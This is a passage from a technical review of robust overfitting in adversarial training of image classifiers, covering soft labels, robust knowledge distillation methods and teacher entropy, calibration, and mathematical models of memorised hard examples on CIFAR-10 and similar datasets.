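Soft labels may help by preserving features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose this explanation, which has little to do with wrong or overconfident labels, in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Wheels help the network tell a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. One-hot labels penalise any probability on "truck", so late in training the network can reduce its loss by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

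A class's raw score is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. To measure this, Wei and colleagues averaged these products for each class over attacked test images to get a profile of the features that support the class. They then computed the cosine similarity between the profiles of every two classes and added up the positive values. A higher total means that the network relies more on shared features.

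In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. The total also fell late in training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and in a vision transformer. When the network learned from a teacher's soft labels, there was little difference between the best epoch and the end.

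#### A model with three classes

A simple mathematical model shows how adversarial training can make a classifier discard a useful feature. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is 0 in the others. By symmetry, the classifier needs only two weights, w₁ for a class's own feature and w₂ for shared ones. The training loss is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, plus a penalty on large weights.

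Against any one wrong class, the correct class leads by w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times the feature it shares with the third class. The attacker can reduce this lead by 2ε(w₁ + w₂). But the loss depends on the stronger of the two wrong classes, so only the smaller of two shared features counts, and its mean is μ − σ/√π. Training therefore keeps a positive w₂ only if

ε < ½(μ − σ/√π)

while w₁ stays positive up to ε = μ/2.

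With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit for shared features is about 0.36. At ε = 0.4, training reduces w₂ to zero, and the correct class has a 66% probability of scoring higher than a given wrong class under attack. If w₂ equalled w₁, the probability would be 71%, because two noisy features are more reliable than one. Minimising the training loss therefore makes the classifier less robust.

Wei and colleagues prove that label smoothing raises the budget at which the classifier stops using shared features. This follows fairly directly from how they write the smoothed loss, which includes a term that rewards higher scores for the wrong classes. In this model, only shared features can raise those scores.

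#### Shared features or less memorisation

The measurements show that reliance on shared features and robust accuracy fall together, but not which causes the other. A network that memorises individual images may come to depend on details peculiar to them, which would make its class profiles less similar. Wei and colleagues themselves expect memorisation to contribute to the decline.

DPLS provides evidence that shared features are not the complete explanation. It divides the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes, so the label of a hard picture of a car gives "truck" and "frog" the same probability. It still improves robust accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, far more than applying the same amount of smoothing to every image. Labels that reflect the similarity between classes might add to this gain. One could test this by giving the correct class the same target as in DPLS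 but dividing the rest according to the network's own predictions.

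## Distilling from confident and from uncertain teachers

DPLS gives a hard image a softer label but treats all the wrong classes alike. A robust teacher network can supply labels that also reflect which classes an image resembles, but how well the student does depends heavily on the teacher. Some published robust networks produce students no better than networks trained on one-hot labels, and one of the worst teachers is the CIFAR-10 network that led RobustBench in June 2026. The most likely reason is that these teachers are very confident about images the student cannot learn.

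### How the methods differ

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) introduced ARD, the basic form of robust distillation, on which the later methods build. ARD trains the student so that its output on an attacked image matches the teacher's output on the clean image. The attack is ordinary PGD against the true label, and Goldblum and colleagues usually left out the optional loss on true labels.

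The experiment compares adversarially robust distillation (ARD) with ordinary distillation, which trains the student only on clean images. The student is a MobileNetV2, and robust accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student, clean images only | Student, ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.61% |
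| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |

When distillation used only clean images, the more robust of the two adversarially trained teachers produced the less robust student. Goldblum and colleagues had already warned that not all robust networks are good teachers. With ARD, the more robust teacher's 12-point lead shrank to 0.2 points between the students. Even a teacher with no robustness produced a student only 2.3 points below the 46.90% of a MobileNetV2 with plain adversarial training. Most of the student's robustness therefore comes from its own training on attacked images, and the teacher mainly contributes better labels. This also explains how a student can surpass its teacher, as when a ResNet-18 reached 51.21% after learning from another ResNet-18 that scored 44.46%.

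Later methods changed the attack, the loss or both. RSLAD, from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021), replaces the true labels with the teacher's soft labels in both the loss and the attack. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) reports that a teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as distillation goes on. Its method, IAD, gives the teacher's output partial weight and relies increasingly on the student's own predictions.

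AdaAD, a 2023 method, searches for the altered image on which the teacher and student disagree most, and trains the student to match the teacher on that image. IGDM, from *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), adds a term to another method's loss. The term compares how much each network's output differs between x − δ and x + δ, where δ is the attacker's change to the image x. If a network responds almost linearly to small changes, this difference is about twice the gradient multiplied by δ, so matching the differences also brings the two networks' gradients closer together.

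| Method | What the attack maximises | What the student learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | Student's loss on the true label | Teacher's output on the clean image |
| RSLAD | Distance from the teacher's output on the clean image | Teacher's output on the clean image |
| AdaAD | Distance between the two networks on the attacked image | Teacher's output on the attacked image |
| IGDM with AdaAD | As in AdaAD | As in AdaAD, plus the change in the teacher's output |

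Involving the teacher in the attack makes training much slower, because every attack step then needs a gradient through a large network. On one GPU, ARD completed about 18 epochs an hour, while AdaAD, which involves the teacher in this way, completed about 1.2.

### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Before their work on the unlearnable set, Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with 15 published teachers and six distillation methods (*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, 2025). The table shows four of the teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. Both accuracy columns give accuracy under AutoAttack, and the students in the table learned with RSLAD.

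| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher | Student | Late decline (PGD, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

The most robust of these teachers produced a student 8 points less robust than the least robust teacher's student. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, which needs no teacher, reached 46.46%, higher than the students distilled from Bartoldson or Gowal.

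A teacher's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well its students will do. Across all 15 teachers, its correlation with the student's average over the six methods is about −0.33, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. This is not enough to conclude that stronger teachers are generally worse.

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* described robust saturation, in which a student improves with a moderately larger teacher but gets worse as the teacher grows further. The older explanation is a capacity gap, in which a small network cannot imitate the complicated outputs of a very large one.

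Lee and Chung's results suggest that teacher size is not the main cause. Gowal and another of the 15 teachers share the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, but their students reached 41.08% and 49.56% with RSLAD. A ResNet-18 teacher had the same capacity as its student, which still reached only 45.33%. The Rebuffi network has nearly six times as many parameters as the Chen network and was almost as good a teacher.

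### Confident labels and adversarial variance

Lee and Chung found that the poor teachers stayed very confident on training images that PGD had altered to fool the student. The good teachers were less certain about many of these images but could still classify them correctly. Students of the poor teachers showed strong robust overfitting after the learning rate fell.

A very confident teacher produces almost one-hot labels, so distillation reduces to plain adversarial training. The results for the Gowal teacher fit this explanation. Its ARD student had 84.39% clean accuracy and 40.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.27% and 40.85% for a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels without a teacher.

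To connect confidence with overfitting, Lee and Chung measured adversarial variance, which is how much a student's answers under attack depend on the particular images it trained on:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves, and train a student on each half with the same teacher.
2. Attack each student separately on a test image, which gives two sets of probabilities, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂.
3. Multiply the two probabilities for each class, take the square root, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Call this average ȳ.
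4. Average KL( ȳ ‖ ŷ ) over the two students, then over all the test images. Repeat with a second random split.

The average loss under attack then equals the loss of ȳ plus the variance. Suppose there are two classes, and the two students give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their average loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 is the loss of ȳ and 0.51 is variance. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the loss of ȳ is still 0.69 but the variance is only 0.02.

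Adversarial variance was 0.006 with the Chen teacher, 0.027 with Rebuffi, 0.083 with Bartoldson and 0.306 with Gowal. The late decline in robust accuracy follows the same order, except that Chen and Rebuffi barely differ. But in the example, both pairs of students disagree about the class, and the variance differs 25-fold only because one pair is more confident. Students of confident teachers will tend to be more confident, so part of the link between teacher confidence and adversarial variance comes from how variance is measured. The late decline doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether answers are right or wrong.

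#### Mixing true labels into the teacher's output

The four teachers differ in architecture, training data and training method as well as in confidence. To vary confidence alone, Lee and Chung kept the Rebuffi teacher and mixed the true label into its output:

target = (1 − α) · (teacher's probabilities) + α · (one-hot label)

If the teacher gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", setting α = 0.5 changes them to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The total probability of the wrong classes shrinks, but their proportions stay the same. Adversarial variance rose steadily with α, and robust overfitting tended to be greater when variance was higher.

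This is stronger evidence than any comparison between teachers, because the teacher stayed the same. The mixing also moved every label towards the truth and corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, so wrong labels can't explain the harm. The result doesn't show which images are responsible, because the mixing sharpened the labels of both easy and hard images.

*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) had reported a related trade-off in experiments with RSLAD. Putting more weight on the original labels raised the student's clean accuracy, while putting more weight on the distilled labels raised its robustness.

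### Transferable samples

Lee and Chung looked for the source of the teacher's confidence in how it responds to attacks on the student. Let δ_S be the change that best fools the student on an image x, and δ_T the change that best fools the teacher T. They call the image transferable if

KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T) )

If an image is transferable, the teacher's prediction on the version attacked against the student is at least as close to its prediction on the version attacked against the teacher as to its prediction on the clean image. If the image is not transferable, the attack against the student hardly changes the teacher's prediction, so the teacher still produces a confident label.

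About 98% of the training images were transferable with the Chen teacher, 68% with Rebuffi, 20% with Bartoldson and 15% with Gowal. Across all 15 teachers, the transferable share correlates with the students' average robust accuracy at about 0.94, far more strongly than the teacher's own robustness does.

But the share also depends on the student. With the Bartoldson teacher, it was about 10% when Lee and Chung sorted the images at epoch 90 of one run. A different training method later raised the final share from 20% to 33%. A high share may therefore be partly a result of successful distillation rather than its cause.

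In a more direct test, they trained a student with the Bartoldson teacher for 90 epochs, sorted the images into groups, and continued training on only one group.

| Images after epoch 90 | Number | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Not transferable | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |
| Transferable | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |

Continuing training on the transferable tenth of the images gave almost the same robust accuracy as using all of them, and slightly more than using the other nine tenths. It also avoided most of the robust overfitting, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. None of the three students came near the 52.21% of the Chen teacher's student, so selecting images did not make up for a poor teacher.

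#### SAAD

Lee and Chung's method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image. For probabilities p over the classes, entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p · log p

An output's entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes have equal shares. An output of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, and an output of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, so an image with the second output would count about 18 times as much as an image with the first. SAAD builds on AdaAD with IGDM, and it is about four times as fast because it approximates the teacher's response to an attack from a single gradient.

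The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The Chen teacher in this table is a wider version of the one above. The Wang teachers were the strongest of their kind for the other two datasets.

| Teacher, dataset | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM with AdaAD | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| Gowal, CIFAR-10 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| Chen, CIFAR-10 | 46.46% | 52.55% | 52.69% |
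| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Wang, Tiny-ImageNet | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

SAAD helps most with the poor teachers, as intended. With the Gowal teacher, it led IGDM by 5.8 points under RayS, an attack that uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain the gain. But SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs, which IGDM normally does not. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to IGDM, its result with the Gowal teacher rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. Averaging therefore accounts for about three fifths of SAAD's advantage with that teacher, and the entropy weights account for most of the rest. RSLAD, a much simpler method, did better with the Chen teacher than SAAD did with either poor teacher.

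A variant, SAAD-C, adds clean distillation mainly for images where the teacher is confident. With the Gowal teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

SAAD gives less weight to images with nearly one-hot labels, which include both easy images and hard ones that the teacher classifies confidently. Other methods reduce the influence of hard images, even though a teacher is likely to be least certain about those. The approaches differ because more weight on a hard image speeds up memorisation if its label is one-hot, but a soft label doesn't push the student to become more certain.

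### Entropy on the unlearnable set

With the Bartoldson teacher, about four fifths of the training images were non-transferable, far too many for all of them to be hard for the student. A confident label on a clear photograph should do little damage, because the student can match it without memorising anything. Lee and Chung (2026) therefore narrowed the explanation to the robustly unlearnable set, the tenth of CIFAR-10 that all their ResNet-18s misclassified under attack, each at its best epoch. They think the cause is confident supervision on images whose robust features the student can't represent, and they treat the lack of transferable images as a symptom.

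The comparison covers two teachers and five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher is a larger relative of the Gowal network, and its average entropy on the unlearnable images is 0.059. The high-entropy teacher is the wider Chen network, whose average on the same images is 1.882. For comparison, an output that gives one class a probability of 0.45 and divides the rest equally among nine others has an entropy of about 1.90.

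| Method | AutoAttack, low entropy | AutoAttack, high entropy | Late decline, low entropy | Late decline, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

Average clean accuracy was almost the same, at 84.33% and 85.10%. Changing the teacher made a difference of about 10 points, while changing the method made a difference of at most 5.5. The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beat the best method with the low-entropy teacher by almost 5 points.

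At the end of training, the students averaged 42.46% and 54.97% accuracy under PGD, a difference of 12.5 points. Adding back the accuracy lost late in training gives rough best-epoch figures of 49.7% and 55.5%. Stopping early would remove about half of the difference, and the remaining 6 points must have arisen before robust overfitting set in.

#### Differences between the teachers besides entropy

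The low-entropy teacher is more robust than the high-entropy one (66.10% against 57.71%), has a different architecture and was trained on generated images. The high-entropy teacher had itself learned from soft labels. Any of these differences might contribute to the result, but three further experiments make entropy on the hard images a more convincing explanation.

Lee and Chung saved a single ResNet-18 at its most robust epoch and again at the end of training, after it had overfitted, then trained new ResNet-18s with each copy as the teacher. The early copy suppressed robust overfitting in its students and the late copy made it worse. The copies share their architecture, data and training method, which rules out capacity as the explanation, but they also differ in robustness on new images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation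 for adversarial robustness* similarly found that, when teachers were stopped at different epochs, the student was most robust if its teacher had stopped at an intermediate point.

In another experiment, Lee and Chung varied the share of hard images instead, replacing between 0% and 20% of the learnable images in their CIFAR-10 training sets with unlearnable ones. As the share rose, robust test accuracy fell markedly both with plain adversarial training and with the smaller Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, it stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which means the student left some images unfitted. Both teachers' students lost the same learnable images, so that loss alone can't explain why accuracy fell only for the Gowal teacher's student. A general difference in quality between the teachers would not obviously make one student so much more sensitive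 to hard images either.

The third experiment varied the perturbation budget. Hardly any images are unlearnable at the smallest budget, so if these images are the problem, the choice of teacher should matter little there. The table gives each teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images and the robust accuracy of its ResNet-18 students at five budgets.

| Teacher | Entropy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
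|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1.906 | 80.18% | 72.03% | 63.37% | 55.47% | 48.11% |
| Rebuffi | 1.582 | 81.42% | 71.13% | 62.12% | 53.48% | 44.46% |
| Bartoldson | 0.872 | 79.89% | 66.70% | 55.05% | 44.39% | 37.27% |
| Gowal | 0.198 | 79.46% | 65.47% | 52.34% | 41.85% | 35.31% |

From 4/255 upwards, the students rank exactly as their teachers' entropies do. At 2/255 the best and worst are only 2 points apart.

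The mixture experiments vary the share of hard images for each teacher, but not the teacher's confidence. Mixing true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's output changes confidence while keeping the teacher fixed. Together, these experiments make a good case that confidence on hard images matters. A more direct test would soften a confident teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images. If its students then did as well as the Chen teacher's, there would be little left for the other differences between the teachers to explain.

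#### Choosing a teacher in advance

Finding the unlearnable set takes 60 trained networks, so Lee and Chung use a cheaper substitute to choose a teacher:

1. Train one network with plain adversarial training and keep its most robust epoch.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack.
3. Give the attacked versions of these images to each candidate teacher and compute the average entropy of its outputs.
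4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across published CIFAR-10 teachers, this average correlated above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy. The result held when the reference network was trained with TRADES instead. Neither the teacher's clean accuracy nor its robust accuracy was a useful predictor. Unlike the transferable share, the criterion can be applied before any distillation, because it does not require a student trained from the candidate teacher.

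The criterion works only among competent teachers. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability on every image would have the highest possible entropy and would teach its student nothing. A useful teacher is confident on images the student can learn and uncertain on those it can't, but the criterion measures only the uncertainty. All the candidates in the experiment were robust networks from RobustBench, so they were already confident on the learnable images.

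### Useful uncertainty is not calibration

Lee and Chung's 2025 paper interprets the good teachers' uncertainty as a sign of better calibration, but its evidence is entropy, and it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A teacher can have high entropy and still be very badly calibrated.

| Teacher | Confidence | Correct | Calibration on these images | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
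| A | 0.99 | 990 | Perfect | Nearly one-hot labels, which the student must memorise |
| B | 0.45 | 800 | Underconfident by 35 points | Soft labels, which it can match without memorising |

Teacher A is more accurate and better calibrated than B, but B is the better teacher for this student. Adjusting B's temperature to correct its confidence would make its labels worse for distillation. Most robust CIFAR-10 networks are underconfident on clean images. This is a problem when a person relies on their confidence, but it may help when another network learns from it.

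The useful amount of teacher uncertainty also depends on the student. A WideResNet-34-10 has less than a third as many unlearnable images as a ResNet-18, so a confident teacher should harm a larger student less. A ranking of teachers for one student architecture may not hold for another.

### Whether a student's confidence matches its teacher's

*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) examines how closely a student reproduces its teacher's confidence near a given image. The paper calls this relative calibration and measures it by the largest difference between the probabilities the two networks give any class, over all changes to the image within the budget. A PGD search for a large difference gives a lower limit on this maximum, and a mathematical relaxation of both networks gives an upper limit.

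Their own method, faithful distillation, attacks both networks at once to make their outputs diverge, much as AdaAD does, and trains the student to match the teacher on the resulting images. It also includes a loss on the true labels of clean images. They tested it on small networks, with a CIFAR-10 teacher that had only 63.09% clean accuracy and students about half its size. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Agreement is the share of test images on which the two networks predict the same class and PGD finds no change that makes their predictions differ.

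| Method | Difference found by PGD | Upper limit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on clean images | 0.388 | 0.983 | 42% |
| ARD | 0.317 | 0.910 | 61% |
| RSLAD | 0.291 | 0.873 | 62% |
| Faithful distillation | 0.245 | 0.864 | 71% |

Faithful distillation brought the student closest to its teacher, but the average difference of 0.245 is still large. For example, a student could have a confidence of 0.65 where its teacher has 0.9. The upper limits are close to 1, the largest possible difference, so they guarantee very little at this budget. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, RSLAD had the smaller differences under PGD (0.081 against 0.089).

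Lamb and colleagues argue that a student that closely imitates a well-calibrated teacher will be well calibrated too. By the same reasoning, a student that imitates a badly calibrated teacher will be badly calibrated in the same way, and the best teachers in Lee and Chung's experiments may well be underconfident. A student can also copy its teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. If it copies a confidence of 0.8 but is right only 70% of the time, it is overconfident.

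Measuring a student's calibration in the usual sense requires its ECE, and neither relative calibration nor teacher entropy is a substitute. Lee and Chung's accuracy figures are indirect evidence of what the ECE would be under attack. Students of the low-entropy teacher learned from almost one-hot labels and classified about 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 42% of attacked test images, so they are probably very overconfident on the latter. Students of the high-entropy teacher learned from much softer labels and classified 83% of attacked training images and 55% of attacked test images correctly, so their confidence under attack should be closer to their accuracy. They classify 85% of clean images correctly, and the same soft labels could leave them underconfident on those images.

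## Mathematical models of memorised hard examples

Experiments on photographs cannot fully separate the effect of memorising hard images from the effects of other changes late in training. Two groups have therefore designed artificial datasets, in which they decide what makes an example hard, and proved what adversarial training does on them. Lee and colleagues used linear classifiers, and Lee and Chung used a small neural network that learns from a teacher. Both proved that hard examples can reduce robustness, but parts of both proofs depend on assumptions that real networks do not meet.

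### Why an attack makes hard examples harder

Lee and colleagues start with a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The margin z is the example's signed distance from the decision boundary, negative if the example lies on the wrong side. Hard examples have small margins.

The gradient from an example with margin z has length 1 − σ(z) times the length of the input. Lee and colleagues assume that all inputs are about equally long, so only the factor 1 − σ(z) matters. An attack with budget ε reduces the margin from z to z − ε. The table gives the factor for three examples with ε = 0.4.

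| Example | Margin | No attack | Attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.475 | 0.097 |
| Easy | 4 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Misclassified | −4 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.006 |

They prove that an attack widens the difference between the gradients of a hard and an easy example (their Theorem 2). In the table, the difference between the first two rows grows from 0.360 to 0.448. The proof requires the hard example to be on the correct side of the boundary and ε to be smaller than the average of the two margins.

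The third row shows why the first condition matters. An example that the classifier gets badly wrong already has almost the largest possible gradient, so an attack adds little. The increase is greatest for examples near the decision boundary, which are not always the hardest. The theorem also concerns absolute differences. In relative terms, the easy example's gradient grows more than the hard one's (48% versus 26%).

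Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the theorem. Lee and colleagues trained networks with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and computed EL2N, the average length of the error vector, after the learning rate fell. EL2N rose markedly with the budget for the 10,000 hardest images and stayed small for the 10,000 easiest. However, the theorem compares gradients in one fixed classifier, so it does not describe what happens as the network learns to fit the hard examples.

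### A classifier with a memorisation feature

Lee and colleagues extend the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one robust feature and many weak, non-robust ones. They add a memorisation feature and divide the data into normal and hard examples. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives the mean of each feature after it is multiplied by the label. Features with a mean of 0 are always exactly 0, and the others vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1.

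| Feature | Normal example | Hard example, in training | Hard example, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | η | 0 | 0 |
| Each non-robust feature | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorisation | 0 | η | βη |

The budget ε lies between βη and η, so an attacker can reverse the average direction of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. During training the memorisation feature is as strong as the robust feature, so the classifier relies on it for hard examples, but on unseen examples that feature is weak enough for an attacker to reverse.

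With m normal and n hard training examples, adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. The other two weights are

robust feature: m/√(m² + n²)  memorisation feature: n/√(m² + n²)

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each added hard example shifts some weight from the robust feature to the memorisation feature. The exact ratio of m to n is less certain because Lee and colleagues derive it by assuming that no input vector is longer than 1, which is not guaranteed when the features are normally distributed.

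They then prove two theorems about accuracy on new examples as n grows:

- **Theorem 6:** clean and robust accuracy both fall on normal examples.
- **Theorem 7:** on hard examples, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls.

Robust accuracy therefore falls on both kinds of example, while overall clean accuracy can rise or fall. Under the paper's approximation for small values of the bias term b (introduced below), overall clean accuracy rises as long as n³ ≤ βm³. With β = 0.25, this allows up to 63% as many hard examples as normal ones. These changes match the pruning experiment, in which removing hard images raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

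#### The role of the bias term

Theorem 6 depends on a detail that has little to do with memorisation. The classifier adds a constant b, the bias, to its score before choosing a class. Its clean accuracy on normal examples is

½ Φ(η + g) + ½ Φ(η − g), with g = b√(m² + n²)/m

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For robust accuracy, η − ε replaces η. The number of hard examples appears only in g. If b = 0, then g = 0 and the accuracy is Φ(η), however many hard examples the training set contains.

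Normal examples have no memorisation feature, so moving weight to that feature shrinks their scores without changing the sign, which alone decides the class. A bias b favours one class and harms the other, and it matters more when the scores are smaller. Lee and colleagues assume that b is not 0, but b does not appear in the loss from which they derive the weights. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so b = 0 would give the highest accuracy on normal examples.

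Lee and colleagues do not estimate the size of the effect, but their formulas make it easy to calculate. With η = 2, ε = 1 and b fixed at 0.5, adding 10,000 hard examples to 40,000 normal ones raises g from 0.500 to 0.515. Calculating the results for hard examples also requires a value for β, here 0.25.

| Test examples | Measure | Without hard training examples | With them | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
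| Normal | Clean | 96.35% | 96.26% | −0.09 |
| Normal | Robust | 81.23% | 81.06% | −0.17 |
| Hard | Clean | 50.0% | 52.7% | +2.7 |
| Hard | Robust | 50.0% | 47.3% | −2.7 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points, about nine times the change calculated here for normal examples. A larger bias would increase the calculated change, but it cannot exceed about 0.8 points with these values of η and ε. A fairer comparison includes hard test examples, since the CIFAR-10 test set also contains them. If they make up a fifth of the test set, the calculated overall robust accuracy falls by 0.68 points, mostly because of the hard examples.

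The numbers are invented, so an exact match would mean little, but the calculation shows that Theorem 6 only weakly explains why hard training images would harm robustness on ordinary test images. Theorem 7 also needs a nonzero bias b. If b were 0, accuracy on unseen hard examples would be 69.1% without an attack and 30.9% with one, whether the training set had one hard example or 10,000.

#### How the model represents memorisation

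In this model, the memorisation feature of a hard example is strong if the example is in the training set and weak if it is not, even though a real image has the same pixels either way. Lee and colleagues introduce this feature to explain the result of their hold-out test, in which networks classified hard images correctly under attack only after training on them. The model therefore assumes the main effect of memorisation instead of deriving it from how a network learns.

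All hard examples in the model also share one memorisation feature, so a single weight is enough to fit them all, whereas a network that memorises photographs has to fit the peculiarities of each one. Because the model describes only the final weights, it cannot explain why robust accuracy first rises and then falls during training.

#### The theorem behind proportional smoothing

Lee and colleagues also use the model to justify DPLS, their method of softening labels in proportion to difficulty. In this version, example i has a robust feature of strength αᵢ and a memorisation feature of strength γᵢ. Harder examples have a smaller αᵢ and a larger γᵢ. The target probability of the correct class, λᵢ, can range from ½ to 1. Lee and colleagues claim in Theorem 9 that the best λᵢ is proportional to αᵢ.

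The proof does not establish this. Its aim is to make the robust feature's weight as large as possible compared with the memorisation feature's weight. Leaving out the final rescaling of the weights, as the proof does, this means maximising

Σᵢ (2λᵢ − 1)(αᵢ − γᵢ)

The printed proof has the opposite sign, which would give the sharpest labels to the hardest examples. Even with the sign corrected, each term is linear in λᵢ, so the best value is always at one end of the allowed range, 1 if αᵢ is larger than γᵢ and ½ if it is smaller. An example with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore gets the same label as one with 0.9 and 0.1.

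A target of ½ for each of two classes cancels an example's effect on the weights, so the best solution in this model is to prune every example beyond a cut-off. DPLS did better than pruning on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 experiments support proportional smoothing and the theorem does not.

### A student that cannot see one feature

Lee and Chung follow a network's weights throughout training. Many earlier theories of adversarial training studied linear models or "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. Lee and Chung cite a 2022 proof that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable to attack, so a theory of robust networks has to allow the weights to change substantially.

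Their artificial images consist of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch carries the signal, which is the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by one of two features, u or v. The other patches contain random noise that is unrelated to the label. The student has a set of filters w and adds up the cubes of their responses:

f(x) = Σ over filters r and patches p of (wᵣ · xₚ)³

A positive total means class +1. Lee and Chung force every filter to ignore v, so images with u are learnable. Images with v are unlearnable because the student can extract only noise from them.

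There are two teachers, both very confident on learnable images. The "good" teacher also does not use v, so it gives each class a probability of ½ on unlearnable images. The "bad" teacher can use v and gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on those images. It is bad only for this student, since both teachers are robust and v is an extra robust feature.

#### What the teacher's probability does to the gradient

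Let z be the student's score for the correct class on an attacked image, and q the probability that the teacher gives that class. The student's own probability is σ(z), and its loss is

q · log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − q) · log(1 + e^z)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z is −q(1 − σ(z)), and that of the second is (1 − q)σ(z). They add up to

σ(z) − q

The gradient is therefore the student's probability minus the teacher's. Plain adversarial training is the case q = 1.

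At the start of training, the student's score z is close to 0, so σ(z) is about ½. If q is also ½, the gradient is zero. If noise happens to raise z to 0.2, then σ(z) is 0.55, and the gradient of 0.05 pushes the score back down. If q is close to 1, the gradient starts at about −½ and training pushes z upwards. On an unlearnable image, the signal patch cannot raise z because the student ignores v, so the student can raise z only by memorising the noise patches.

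Lee and Chung prove results for q = ½ and for q extremely close to 1, and the formula suggests what would happen in between. The last column below gives the response to a noise patch at which the push stops, assuming one filter responds to one patch.

| q | Initial push on z | Score at which the push stops | Response needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 1.66 |

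In this model, moderate uncertainty in the teacher delays memorisation more than it prevents it. A teacher with q = 0.7 would slow memorisation to about two fifths of its speed in plain adversarial training, but the student would still learn more than half the response to noise that it learns at q = 0.99, because the score is the cube of the response. This case matters when applying the theory because real teachers are rarely completely uncertain.

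#### The order of events

The proof divides training into stages:

1. **The student learns u.** Every learnable image pushes the filters in the same direction, so at least one filter soon responds strongly to u.
2. **Learnable images lose their influence.** The student is now confident about them, so their gradients fade.
3. **Unlearnable images keep pushing.** With plain adversarial training or a bad teacher, their gradients remain large because learning u does nothing for them.
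4. **The student memorises noise.** The response to a noise patch grows in proportion to its own square, so it grows very slowly at first and then quickly.
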